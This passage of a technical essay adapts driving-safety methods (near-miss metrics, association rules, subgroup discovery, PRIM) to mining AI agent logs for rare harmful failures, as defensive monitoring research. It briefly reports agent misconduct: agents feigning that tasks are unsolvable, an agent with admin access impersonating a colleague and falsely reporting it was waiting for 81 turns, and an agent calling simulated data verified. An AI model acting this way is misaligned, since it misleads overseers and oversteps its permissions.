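The guide by Dubois and colleagues describes a comparable seven-step process for agents: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate the scanner and use the results. A scanner automatically detects a pattern in logs. It can be a simple program that looks for fixed text, or can use a judge. The guide's examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching logs and running scanners on them.

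To prepare their database, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs and gave the metadata fields the same names across evaluations. This left 1,247 runs by four models. Removing incomplete runs makes sense when measuring skill, but it could be a mistake when searching for dangerous failures, since a run may be incomplete because the agent destroyed its own environment. The guide does say that the choice should depend on the purpose.

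Keyword scanners work well when the wording is fixed. One of the guide's examples searches tool responses for "command not found" and returns the message, the missing command and the tool, which is enough to fill in a variable for tool errors.

The researchers' keyword search fell short because refusals vary too much in wording. Some agents never refused openly but gave up, claiming that the exercise was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the sandbox. A longer list of keywords would have helped only with phrases that somebody had already seen.

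The researchers replaced the keywords with a judge that assigned each run to one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting the task). The judge had to read whole runs, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying the run, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

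They then checked a model-based scanner against a researcher's labels for 400 runs. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of refusals found, and 1 is perfect. The scanner also chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. However, refusal is a fairly clear-cut behaviour, and the scanner may be less accurate on vaguer ones. The high score also didn't mean that the categories were right. The researchers noticed the agents that gave up with an excuse only while reviewing these results, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

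Even a very accurate scanner can hide the effect of a rare condition. Suppose a condition occurs in 10 of 100,000 runs and makes the agent fail half the time, while the failure rate in all other runs is 0.1%. A scanner finds all ten but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 100 runs. Of the 110 flagged runs, about five end in failure, so the failure rate under the condition appears to be less than 5% instead of 50%. One person could read the 110 flagged runs in a few days and correct the error.

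### What logs leave out

A scanner can only find what was recorded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but less often record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that applied to its actions. Inputs and outputs are visible in every call, whereas developers have to deliberately link an action to a permission. Some tools reconstruct the missing reasoning from what the agent read and did, but the result is a guess.

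Leaving permissions out of the log can badly distort a comparison. Suppose the clean-up agent has access to every bucket in 1,000 runs, uses that access in 20 of them and does damage in 10. The failure rate with broad access is 1%. But if the log records the access only when the agent uses it, just 20 runs appear to have broad access, and the failure rate looks like 50%. Developers who run their own sandboxes set the permissions themselves, so they can avoid this error by saving the full configuration with each run.

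Wang and colleagues also found that logs often lose the connections between agents. If one agent passes a task to another, the log may contain the steps of both without showing which message led to which action. An analyst may then be unable to tell whether a conflicting instruction reached the agent that deleted the files.

Logs in a common format can still use the same field name for different things. Two systems might both have a field called "tool errors", but one includes failed calls that the software retried automatically, while the other counts only failures that the agent saw. In a merged database, agents on the first system would seem to have seen more errors than they did.

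### Conditions that no variable captures

Researchers can describe the vehicles in any highway recording by their positions, speeds and accelerations, but an agent's situation consists largely of text, and any sentence in it might matter. Suppose the clean-up agent deletes live files in 30% of runs in which the bucket's name contains "temp", and never otherwise. If 2% of buckets have such a name, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. The log of every run includes the name, but the table above has no variable for it. Unless names are related to one of the table's six variables, the failure rate will be about 0.6% at every setting of every variable, so a search over them will find nothing.

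Descriptions of driving situations also leave out relevant details, but far fewer than descriptions of a file system full of documents. For example, a list of vehicle positions and speeds would not include police hand signals, which played a part in Waymo's November recall.

A longer list of variables would help only up to a point. Neurohr and colleagues explain that a logical scenario has a fixed, finite set of variables. This makes it easy to generate thousands of tests from the scenario, but the scenario is unsuitable for classifying recorded runs, which may contain anything. For classification, they recommend abstract scenarios, which state a constraint in formal logic and leave everything else open. For the clean-up agent, one constraint would be "a lookup of when the file was last used failed at some point before the agent deleted it". This applies to runs of any length with any number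 of files. Experts usually write the constraints, though, so somebody must already suspect what to look for.

Language models can make such constraints easier to write. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (Chen and Greer, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language query, such as one for a truck cutting off a car and making it brake hard, into a program that searches driving recordings. The program combines functions from a fixed library, such as one that finds objects near another object. Models sometimes confused "a car in front of a pedestrian" with "a pedestrian in front of a car", which produced a program that ran without an error message but searched for the wrong thing.

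Even with improved instructions, the best version, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), reached an F1 score of only 0.66 at deciding whether a recording contained the scenario. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a fixed library would still limit which queries the system can express.

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category to the judges' list and asking for an explanation, which can reveal patterns that nobody had foreseen. Clustering runs by text similarity needs no list, but irrelevant details can affect the clusters, as the distant car did on the highway.

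The simplest precaution is to keep the full text of every run. If someone later suspects that bucket names matter, a keyword scanner can add that variable to all the old runs in minutes, but it can't add a permission that no one recorded.

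## Measuring how close a run came to harm

Each run's record in the database needs an outcome as well as conditions. If the outcome is only whether harm occurred, a rare failure gives very few positive cases to study. For example, if an agent deletes live data in 1 run in 10,000, then 50,000 runs contain about five deletions, and a condition present in three of those five could be a trigger or a coincidence. Suppose that in 1 run in 200 the agent issues the same deletion command, but it fails only because someone else has the files open. The 50,000 runs then also contain about 250 of these near misses.

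Traffic researchers use near misses because crashes are rare and random, and crash reports often lack details such as how the people involved behaved (*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis*, 2025). In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) credit General Motors with popularising the study of traffic conflicts in 1968. They add that accidents alone are a small sample, so a safety argument based only on them is open to large statistical variation.

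Near misses help only if they have the same causes as accidents. In the deletion example they do, since the agent behaved identically and only luck differed. If testers counted every run with an error message as a near miss, they would have far more data, but most of it would be unrelated to what causes accidents.

### Time to collision and headway

To find near misses automatically, engineers calculate criticality metrics, which are numbers for how close a situation came to harm. The best known is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as predicted. When one car follows another in the same lane at constant speed, the formula is:

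time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car at 25 m/s is 30 m behind a car at 15 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision is 3 seconds. This value changes during a drive, so researchers often compare the lowest value with a threshold. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, sets the limit for near misses at 1.0 second. A drive with a lowest value of 1.2 seconds would therefore count as critical under the first threshold but not the second.

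Suppose one car is 5 m behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so there is no finite time to collision, and a search for short times to collision would miss this drive. Headway, the time the car behind needs to reach the spot where the car ahead is now, is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17 seconds. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and both cars can brake equally hard, the car behind must start braking within that time to avoid a crash.

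One weakness of headway is that it ignores the speed of the car ahead. A car driving at 30 m/s, 60 m behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds whether the car ahead is moving at the same speed or standing still.

Neither metric suits crossings. Time to collision is often infinite there, because simple models treat cars as points, and two points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant. Researchers can instead use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the next entering it. Salah and colleagues stress that nobody knows this value until the second road user has arrived. It is therefore useful for searching recordings afterwards, but not for warning a driver.

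### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Westhofen and colleagues reviewed more than 30 metrics. They call a metric valid if it closely reflects the actual probability and severity of an accident, and they conclude that validity usually depends on the type of scenario. Time to collision works well when one car follows another but much less well at intersections. Salah and colleagues also conclude that no single metric is valid everywhere.

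The right choice of metric also depends on its use. A metric for filtering a large collection of recordings needs high sensitivity, meaning that it flags most of the situations that really were critical. False alarms only add reviewing time. A metric for deciding when a car should brake also needs high specificity, meaning few alarms in harmless situations, because braking for no reason is itself dangerous. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend listing an application's requirements before choosing metrics for it. Their list of requirements rests on expert judgement, and they describe it as open to debate.

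Log mining resembles filtering. A researcher who ranks 50,000 runs and reads only the top 200 can tolerate 150 false alarms, but will miss a dangerous run ranked 40,000th.

### Near misses in agent runs

Agent researchers have adopted the term near miss. In an example from *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels the booking without looking up the date. If the customer is right, the database ends up as it should and the agent passes the test.

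Researchers at IBM count a near miss when an agent changes data without first getting the information the company's policy requires. Their program runs code that enforces the policy, notes which lookups the code needs, and searches the earlier part of the run for those lookups or equivalent ones. They tested six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data had a correct outcome but contained a near miss.

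In SOTIF terms, the agent's readiness to skip the lookup would be a functional insufficiency, and a customer who gives the wrong date would be a triggering condition. The near miss exposes the weakness before such a customer turns up.

The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes instead of runs. In successful runs by a standard agent, 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup. The figure for telecom tasks was zero, but the paper attributes this to a limitation of the check and warns against reading it as evidence of good behaviour.

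Rule violations can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks for procedural violations in runs with perfect outcome scores. In 449 of the 723 violations, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. A researcher who counted every violation as a near miss would mostly be counting message-formatting errors.

### Irreversibility, permissions and severity

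A skipped lookup counts as a near miss only where a written policy requires the lookup. A more general metric would score every step of a run, as time to collision does for every moment of a drive.

One possible measure is how irreversible the agent's next action is. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents that use tools, assigns each proposed tool call to a reversibility class and estimates its expected loss. The expected loss is the probability that the call is wrong multiplied by the severity of the consequence if it is, rated from 0 to 1. A call with a 2% chance of being wrong and a severity of 0.9 scores 0.018, while a call with a 30% chance and a severity of 0.05 scores slightly less, at 0.015. Depending on the estimates, the system may run the call, check it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user or refuse.

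Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies a similar idea to real use. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Both works rate actions that an agent has proposed or taken. For near misses, rating the worst action the agent could take would be more useful, though this measure is hypothetical. At PocketOS, the rating would have jumped when the agent found the token, before it deleted anything. However, an agent with a command line can nearly always do something irreversible, so for many coding agents the rating would be at its maximum from the first step and would not distinguish one run from another.

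Permissions could be another measure. For the storage clean-up agent, a simple metric would be the number of buckets from which it can delete files. This is also my illustration, since Anthropic's analysis mentions permissions only as a safeguard. It found that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do, but not how likely it is to do it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Without administrator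 rights, it would probably still have failed the task, but it could not have changed the user directory.

A judge's severity score is the most flexible candidate measure, and it is already in use. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of each tool call in the sample from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and averaged the scores for similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. The scores are meant for comparing actions, so 3.6 does not mean twice the risk of 1.7.

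The judge rated each call in isolation because Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' calls into whole runs. A harmful sequence of harmless-looking calls would therefore get low scores. Judges can also miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When a judge scores the steps of a whole run, it should see only the steps up to the one it is scoring. Otherwise it may give a step a high score merely because harm followed.

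### Resampling what happens next

The fourth candidate is the share of possible continuations that end in harm. Suppose a tester saves the complete state of the sandbox and the agent just before step 12 of a run, then lets the agent continue from there 50 times. If the agent deletes live data in 4 of them, the estimated risk at step 12 is 8%. The original run may still have ended well, and its log would then look the same as the log of a run that was never in danger.

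Repeating this at other steps shows where the risk arises. If 30 of 50 continuations from step 13 end in deletion, something at step 12 raised the risk from 8% to 60%, so step 12 is the place to look for a triggering condition.

This candidate comes closest to what driving researchers mean by criticality, which Westhofen and colleagues define as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Their review includes a metric that works the same way, by simulating many paths that the road users might take from a given moment and estimating the probability of a collision.

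The step-by-step calculation above is an illustration, but its parts exist in published work on agents. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, is the closest match. It replays logged runs to find where a modified agent would act differently. When the outcome after that point is unclear, it continues a sample of the runs from saved snapshots, counts the harmful endings and calculates a bound on the probability of harm.

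*Divergent Paths* (2026) resamples only the last step and measures correctness instead of harm. It took 200 runs of a medical test per model and generated the final diagnosis ten more times for each run. The evidence gathered in a run mostly determined whether the diagnosis was right. But in a substantial minority of runs, weaker models were about as likely to be right as wrong, so a single logged outcome would be a poor guide to the risk in those runs.

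Resampling a 30-step run with 50 continuations from every step would take about as much computing as 750 complete runs, since the average continuation covers half of the run. Even then, the estimates are imprecise. If 4 of the 50 continuations from a step end in harm, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. If the true risk is 0.1%, there would be no harmful endings about 95% of the time. A tester could reduce the computing by resampling only at steps flagged by a metric that is easier to compute. Multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events, uses a metric in a related way to decide which runs to continue.

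An alternative is to pool existing logs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two studies that used tens of thousands of runs to estimate the chance, at each step, that an agent would claim a reward too early, given that it had not already done so. The same method would work for harmful events, but evaluations seldom record the necessary data for each attempt.

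Whichever method they use, testers have to decide what counts as a harmful ending. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines what agents do after a block of code fails partway through. It compares database snapshots taken before the failure, after it and at the end of the run, and calls an action harmful if it makes a change the task did not allow. Even so, two sets of labels agreed on only 169 of 200 cases. In the example, a disagreement about two of the 50 continuations could change the estimate from 8% to 4% or 12%.

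### Warnings in failed runs

A different kind of early-warning measure would look for evidence that the agent is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering, and traced the error that led to each failure back to its origin. In the runs where they could measure this position in steps, the median origin was 18% of the way through.

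In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

So a warning measure would often have had something to detect well before the run ended. A judge could list the agent's current assumptions and check each one against the tool responses so far. The researchers estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence the agent had not used would have found the error in 74% of the runs, but they did not rerun the agents to test this.

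The study includes no successful runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such a measure would raise. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 runs fail, and that 72% of the failed runs and 30% of the successful ones contain contradicting evidence. The measure would flag about seven failed runs and 297 successful ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

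The evidence has two other weaknesses. Claude did the annotation, and the researchers have no figures yet on how well human annotators would agree with it. The failures were also mild. In 92 runs, no action touched a system outside the task, so it is unknown whether warnings are as common before a severe failure, such as an agent deleting a database.

An alarm also does not prevent a failure by itself. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) therefore estimates separately whether an agent has received faulty information and whether refreshing that information would improve the outcome. Whether an alarm prevents the failure matters less for log mining, because a researcher who reads a flagged run the next day only needs to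 learn from it.

### Harms outside the metric

Engineers build metrics around harms they already fear, which is a serious weakness when they are searching for unknown ones. When Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, the time to collision could have been infinite throughout. If testers rank an agent's runs by the risk of deleting data, a run in which the agent leaks a medical appointment may rank last.

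The reviews of driving research support this objection. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for identifying safety-critical scenarios mostly concern collision avoidance and edge cases. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for covering only predefined metrics and recommend adding expert knowledge to find cases that no dataset contains.

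Searching for the highest score on a metric can also produce uninformative tests. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios often make other cars ram the tested car from the side. No driver could avoid such a crash, so it reveals little about the tested car. An agent tester who searched for the highest severity scores might likewise end up with tasks that no user would set.

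The usual reply is to combine several metrics that work differently. Three invented runs of an office agent show how this helps.

| What happens in the run | Can the action be undone? | Buckets the agent can delete from | Judge's severity score | Continuations that delete live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes an outdated folder, as asked | No | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Finds a token for all storage and ignores it | Yes | 40 | 2 | 8% |
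| Emails a customer list to the wrong person | No | 0 | 9 | 0% |

Permissions and resampling identify the token, and the severity score identifies the leak. Irreversibility flags the leak too, but it also flags the harmless deletion.

To find unknown hazards, it is safer to read the highest-ranked runs on each metric separately than to require high scores on several at once. Westhofen and colleagues describe a metric for intersections that counts the acceleration needed to avoid a crash only if the cars would also reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but a tester who required both a high severity score and a high risk of deletion would discard the leak in the table. Salah and colleagues also keep the components of risk separate, because different components call for different responses.

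Combining metrics helps only if they miss different kinds of harm. All four candidates depend to some extent on someone's idea of harm, so a kind of damage nobody has thought of could score low on all of them. Testers can partly guard against this by also reading a random sample of runs that no metric flagged.

Wang, Wen and colleagues kept seeing runs end in one such failure while reading them for another purpose. The model provider's content filter rejected a request, the agent coordinating the others crashed, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search found the crash in 26 of 58 runs of one system. Most of the resulting answers were already labeled in the dataset as the fault of some other agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

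## Finding conditions that separate failed runs from successful ones

Once every run in the database has a list of conditions and an outcome, a program can search for conditions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The search is simplest if every run is already labeled as failed or successful. The label can come from a program that checks the final state of the files, from a judge, or from a threshold on a criticality metric, in which case near misses also count as failures. Finding failures that the labels don't cover requires other methods.

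### Scoring a failure rule

A failure rule has the form "condition → failure". The arrow means that the condition is statistically associated with failure, so most runs that meet the condition may still succeed. In *Data Mining-based Techniques*, Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues (2025) use such rules to locate mistakes in programs.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 runs, and in 200 of them the agent deleted live data. In 1,000 of the runs the agent encountered an expired credential, and 60 of those 1,000 failed. Three numbers describe the rule "expired credential → failure":

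- Support is the number of runs with both the condition and a failure, here 60. Some researchers give it as a share of all runs, here 0.06%.
- Confidence is the share of runs with the condition that fail: 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. It is the same quantity as P(F|C).
- Lift is the confidence divided by the overall failure rate: 6% ÷ 0.2%, or 30. A lift of 1 would mean that failures are no more common with the condition than in the log as a whole.

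It also helps to know the rule's coverage, the share of all failures that it accounts for. This rule covers 60 of the 200 failures, or 30%, so the other 140 need a different explanation.

Each of these measures can be misleading on its own. A confidence of 6% is high here, even though it looks weak, because only 0.14% of the runs without an expired credential fail. Cellier and colleagues note that there is no absolute threshold for a good confidence value. Lift has a maximum of 1 divided by the overall failure rate, or 500 here, and even a useless condition reaches it if it fits one failed run and nothing else, as an exact timestamp would.

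Lift also depends on what else is in the log. Cellier and colleagues show that adding a successful test without the condition raises lift but leaves support and confidence unchanged. If a developer adds 100,000 easy runs with no expired credentials and no failures, the lift in the example doubles from 30 to 60, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Labelling errors can lower lift. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of the successful runs in the original log as failed, that adds about 100 false failures. Confidence stays close to 6%, but lift falls from 30 to about 20.

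### Rules from software debugging

Association rules come from retail, where analysts searched shopping baskets for goods that customers buy together. In debugging, each test of a program takes the place of a basket, and its contents are the numbers of the lines that ran and the result, pass or fail. Cellier and colleagues demonstrate this on a small program that takes three side lengths and reports what kind of triangle they form. They changed one number in line 84, after which the program no longer recognised some triangles, such as one with sides 3, 2 and 3. A search for failure rules then looks for lines that ran in many failed tests but few successful ones.

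Line 84 also runs in tests that pass, so the rule has exceptions. Association rules allow exceptions, but formal concept analysis rejects a rule after a single one. That would be too strict for agents, because it would miss a condition that makes an agent fail half the time.

For an agent, the basket would hold conditions recorded before the harmful action, such as an expired credential or a failed lookup. Apriori, a widely used algorithm, starts with single conditions and discards those with too little support. It then combines the remaining conditions into pairs, the remaining pairs into triples, and so on, discarding those with too little support at each step. Discarding early is safe because adding a condition can't increase support. If only four failed runs had a full disk, at most four had both a full disk and an expired credential.

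Combinations of conditions are worth examining because adding a condition can raise confidence and lift. Suppose the agent could also reach a working token in 80 of the 1,000 runs with an expired credential, and 48 of those 80 failed. The pair of conditions has a confidence of 60%. Only 12 of the other 920 runs with an expired credential failed, or 1.3%, so most of the failures occurred when both conditions were present.

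When failures are rare, a minimum support based on all runs can be too high. Only 0.2% of the runs fail, so a search that requires a condition and failure to occur together in at least 1% of all runs will find nothing. A minimum of, say, ten failed runs makes more sense.

### Weighing size against failure rate

A related method, subgroup discovery, searches for parts of a dataset where an outcome differs from that in the dataset as a whole. The basic difficulty is that very small subgroups can look extreme without meaning anything, while very large ones cannot differ much from the whole (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*).

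Most methods combine size and difference into one score. A classic one is weighted relative accuracy:

weighted relative accuracy = share of runs in the subgroup × (failure rate in the subgroup − overall failure rate)

For the expired credential, this is 0.01 × (0.06 − 0.002), or 0.00058. Multiplying that by 100,000 runs gives 58 failures beyond the two expected in 1,000 average runs. The table compares four conditions from the same invented log.

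| Condition | Runs | Failures | Confidence | Lift | Failures beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool error | 20,000 | 90 | 0.45% | 2.25 | 50 |
| Expired credential | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 30 | 58 |
| Expired credential and working token | 80 | 48 | 60% | 300 | 48 |
| One exact timestamp | 1 | 1 | 100% | 500 | 1 |

A developer would learn the most from the pair, but lift ranks the timestamp first and weighted relative accuracy ranks the expired credential first. Weighted relative accuracy even ranks "any tool error" above the pair.

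Yang and colleagues object that any single score commits the analyst to one trade-off. They also show that weighting a score by subgroup size does not remove noise. In a simulation, they compared a real subgroup covering 8% of the population with a larger random sample of the population. With 30 cases from the real subgroup, a common size-weighted score ranked the random sample higher more than 20% of the time.

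Their alternative is to set a minimum size and find the most unusual subgroup at least that large. In the table, requiring at least 50 runs and then choosing the highest confidence selects the pair. They also prove that if the data consists of regions that are each uniform inside, then for any minimum size, some best subgroup consists of whole regions plus part of at most one more. If a subgroup mixes regions with different failure rates, dropping the less extreme part makes it more unusual, so the only reason to keep that part is to reach the minimum size.

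The best subgroup may need an "or" in its definition. For example, an agent might delete live data when it has an expired credential and a working token, or when a lookup of a file's last use has failed. Methods that can only join conditions with "and" will describe one of these cases at a time.

Subgroup searches also need to avoid checking every combination. *SubROC* (2025), which looks for groups on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, does this by calculating an upper bound on the score that any narrower version of a group could reach. In the example, a narrower version of "expired credential" could at best keep all 60 failures and drop all 940 successes, for a score just under 60. If the search has already found a condition that scores 70, it can skip every combination that includes "expired credential".

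### Decision trees

Yang and colleagues find their regions with a decision tree. Given labelled runs, the algorithm picks the condition that best separates failures from successes, splits the runs by whether they meet it, and repeats this within each part. In the example, it might split the runs first by whether the credential had expired, and then by whether a working token was in reach. The conditions along the path to each final group, or leaf, form a rule.

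Trees built to predict accurately can miss rare failures. If 0.2% of runs fail, a tree that predicts success for every run is right 99.8% of the time. An analyst should therefore ignore the predictions and look for leaves with a high failure rate. Trees are also unstable. Arzamasov (2019) warns in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* that a common tree algorithm can produce very different rules from two datasets about the same phenomenon, and that it may include irrelevant variables.

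A decision tree algorithm chooses one split at a time, so it can miss conditions that matter only together. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong backups whenever the user and the storage tool write dates differently, one with the day first and the other with the month first. If users and tools each use either format half the time, independently of each other, the failure rate is the same for both user formats and both tool formats, so the algorithm has no basis for splitting on either one. A search through all pairs of conditions would find the mismatch.

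### Trimming a box

The patient rule induction method (PRIM) is designed to find conditions that are ranges of numbers. Analysts use it in scenario discovery, which *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes as a quantitative way to find the future circumstances under which a planned policy would fall short of its aims. An analyst might simulate a water policy under thousands of combinations of rainfall and population growth, then identify where it fails. Sandbox testing of an agent has a similar structure, with the agent in place of the policy.

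PRIM works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all the runs. Each side of the box is the range of one variable.
2. For each variable, consider removing the runs with the lowest values or those with the highest. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) gives 5% of the data as a typical slice. Make the cut that leaves the highest failure rate in the box.
3. Repeat until the box contains too few runs to continue.
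4. Expand the box again wherever this does not lower the failure rate.
5. To find another box, remove the runs in the finished one and start again, a step that *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) calls covering.

Suppose the storage clean-up agent has completed 10,000 runs, with budgets spread evenly from 5 to 200 steps and the share of files in use spread evenly from 0% to 10%. All 100 failures occurred in runs with a budget below 44 steps and more than 8% of the files in use. Each condition covers a fifth of its range, so about 4% of the runs meet both. Each PRIM cut keeps 95% of the runs still in the box. After 63 ideal cuts, which remove no failures, about 400 runs remain and the failure rate has risen from 1% to about 25%. A decision tree that halved the data with every question would have about 300 runs left after only five questions. PRIM is "patient" because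 its cuts are small, so one bad cut loses little and later cuts can make up for it.

In practice, chance affects which cuts PRIM makes. The first slice contains 500 runs and, at a failure rate of 1%, about five failures, but chance alone could easily make that one or nine. Arzamasov shows that with few runs, PRIM's boxes are largely random. The proposed remedy is to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the available runs, use it to label many new points, and run PRIM on those points. In tests on simulated electrical grids and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. However, the basic derivation assumes that the simulation adds no noise of its own, and an agent does add noise.

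Arzamasov also describes two safeguards in PRIM. It chooses the final box by its failure rate on a separate set of runs. It also returns all the earlier, larger boxes, so an expert can pick a different balance between confidence and coverage. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that trees often do better than PRIM on both measures, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

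For agents, PRIM would suit budgets, deadlines and error counts, but it is less suited to a rare yes-or-no condition. To isolate an expired credential that occurs in 1% of runs, a single cut would have to remove the other 99%, whereas PRIM is designed to remove a small share of the runs at each step.

### The Bosch lidar study

All of these methods can only find conditions already in the database. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), people supplied the missing conditions. The study examined when a lidar system, which uses lasers, fails to detect an object. The recordings came from a car with four lidar sensors on its roof, driven mostly on European highways. A neural network detected objects in the recordings, and the researchers counted every labelled object without a matching detection as missed.

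They began with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Experts chose the arrows. In their network, the system might miss an object because something blocked it (occlusion), it was partly cut off (truncation), or there were reflections. Reflections depended on the road surface and the light, which depended on the weather. The researchers then filled in the probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data.

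The researchers used the other 20% to find scenes that the network explained badly. Suppose the network gives a fully visible object a 2% chance of being missed, and the lidar system misses it. To judge how surprising this is, they calculated a p-value, which is the share of outcomes in the first 80% of the data that were at least as unlikely. They counted an outcome as surprising if its p-value was below 5%, and flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects had surprising outcomes. In a scene with 20 objects, two would be enough. The test can also flag a scene in which the system detected objects that the network had given a high chance of being missed.

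On average, the test flagged 3.68% of the scenes, few enough for people to review. Experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed objects. They saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 of them, and in the other 29 they found no explanation and accepted the result as chance. They named traffic density and vehicle size most often, in 20 scenes each. In eight scenes they blamed labeling errors, which are a problem with the data rather than a road condition. The experts had to identify the conditions themselves, because the algorithm only selected scenes for review.

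The researchers then changed the network, one variable at a time, and counted how many scenes the test still flagged.

| Change to the network | What the network had to explain | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
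| Add highway or city | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The 24.5% fall means that the network explained more scenes, not that the car missed fewer objects. The result for city driving was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from cities. Some other suggested conditions, such as cars loaded on a trailer, went untested because nobody had labelled them. Adee and colleagues also tested the new conditions on the same recordings they had used to find them. They acknowledge that a missing variable could account for the apparent effect of traffic density.

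The approach could help agent testers who already know some triggers. A network that included the expired credential and the working token would predict failures in those 80 runs, so testers could skip the 48 failures there. The other 152 failures would stand out, and testers could read them for conditions missing from the database.

### When chance looks like a pattern

The Bosch experts suggested ten conditions for missed objects. A program can test far more, but as it tests more, more are likely to match the failures by chance. It can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples from 100 yes-or-no conditions. If it also considers the absence of each condition, the number of triples grows eightfold, to about 1.3 million.

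Suppose that none of the 100 conditions affects failure, and that each occurs independently in 10% of the 100,000 runs. A typical triple then occurs in 100 runs, which should contain 0.2 failures at the overall failure rate of 0.2%. Two failures would give the triple a lift of 10. About 1.7% of triples would have two or more failures by chance, so around 2,800 of the 161,700 possible triples would have a lift of 10 or more despite having no effect. *Tempo* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring subgroups with domain experts, also warns about running too many subgroup analyses.

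The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 161,700 triples, a threshold of 5% becomes about 3 in 10 million. A triple that occurs in 100 runs then needs at least six failures to pass. This removes nearly all false positives, but also some real discoveries. A triple that truly makes the agent fail 3% of the time, 15 times the overall rate, would produce about three failures in 100 runs and usually go unnoticed.

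The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false rules among those reported, for example to 10%. This suits log mining better, because a tester will check the reported rules anyway and can tolerate two wrong ones out of 20.

Both corrections use p-values, which are hard to calculate when conditions overlap and the search skips some combinations. A more direct check is to shuffle the failure labels among the runs and repeat the entire search. Any rule found this way is due to chance. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst knows how high the best rule tends to score by chance, and can keep only the rules from the original data that score higher.

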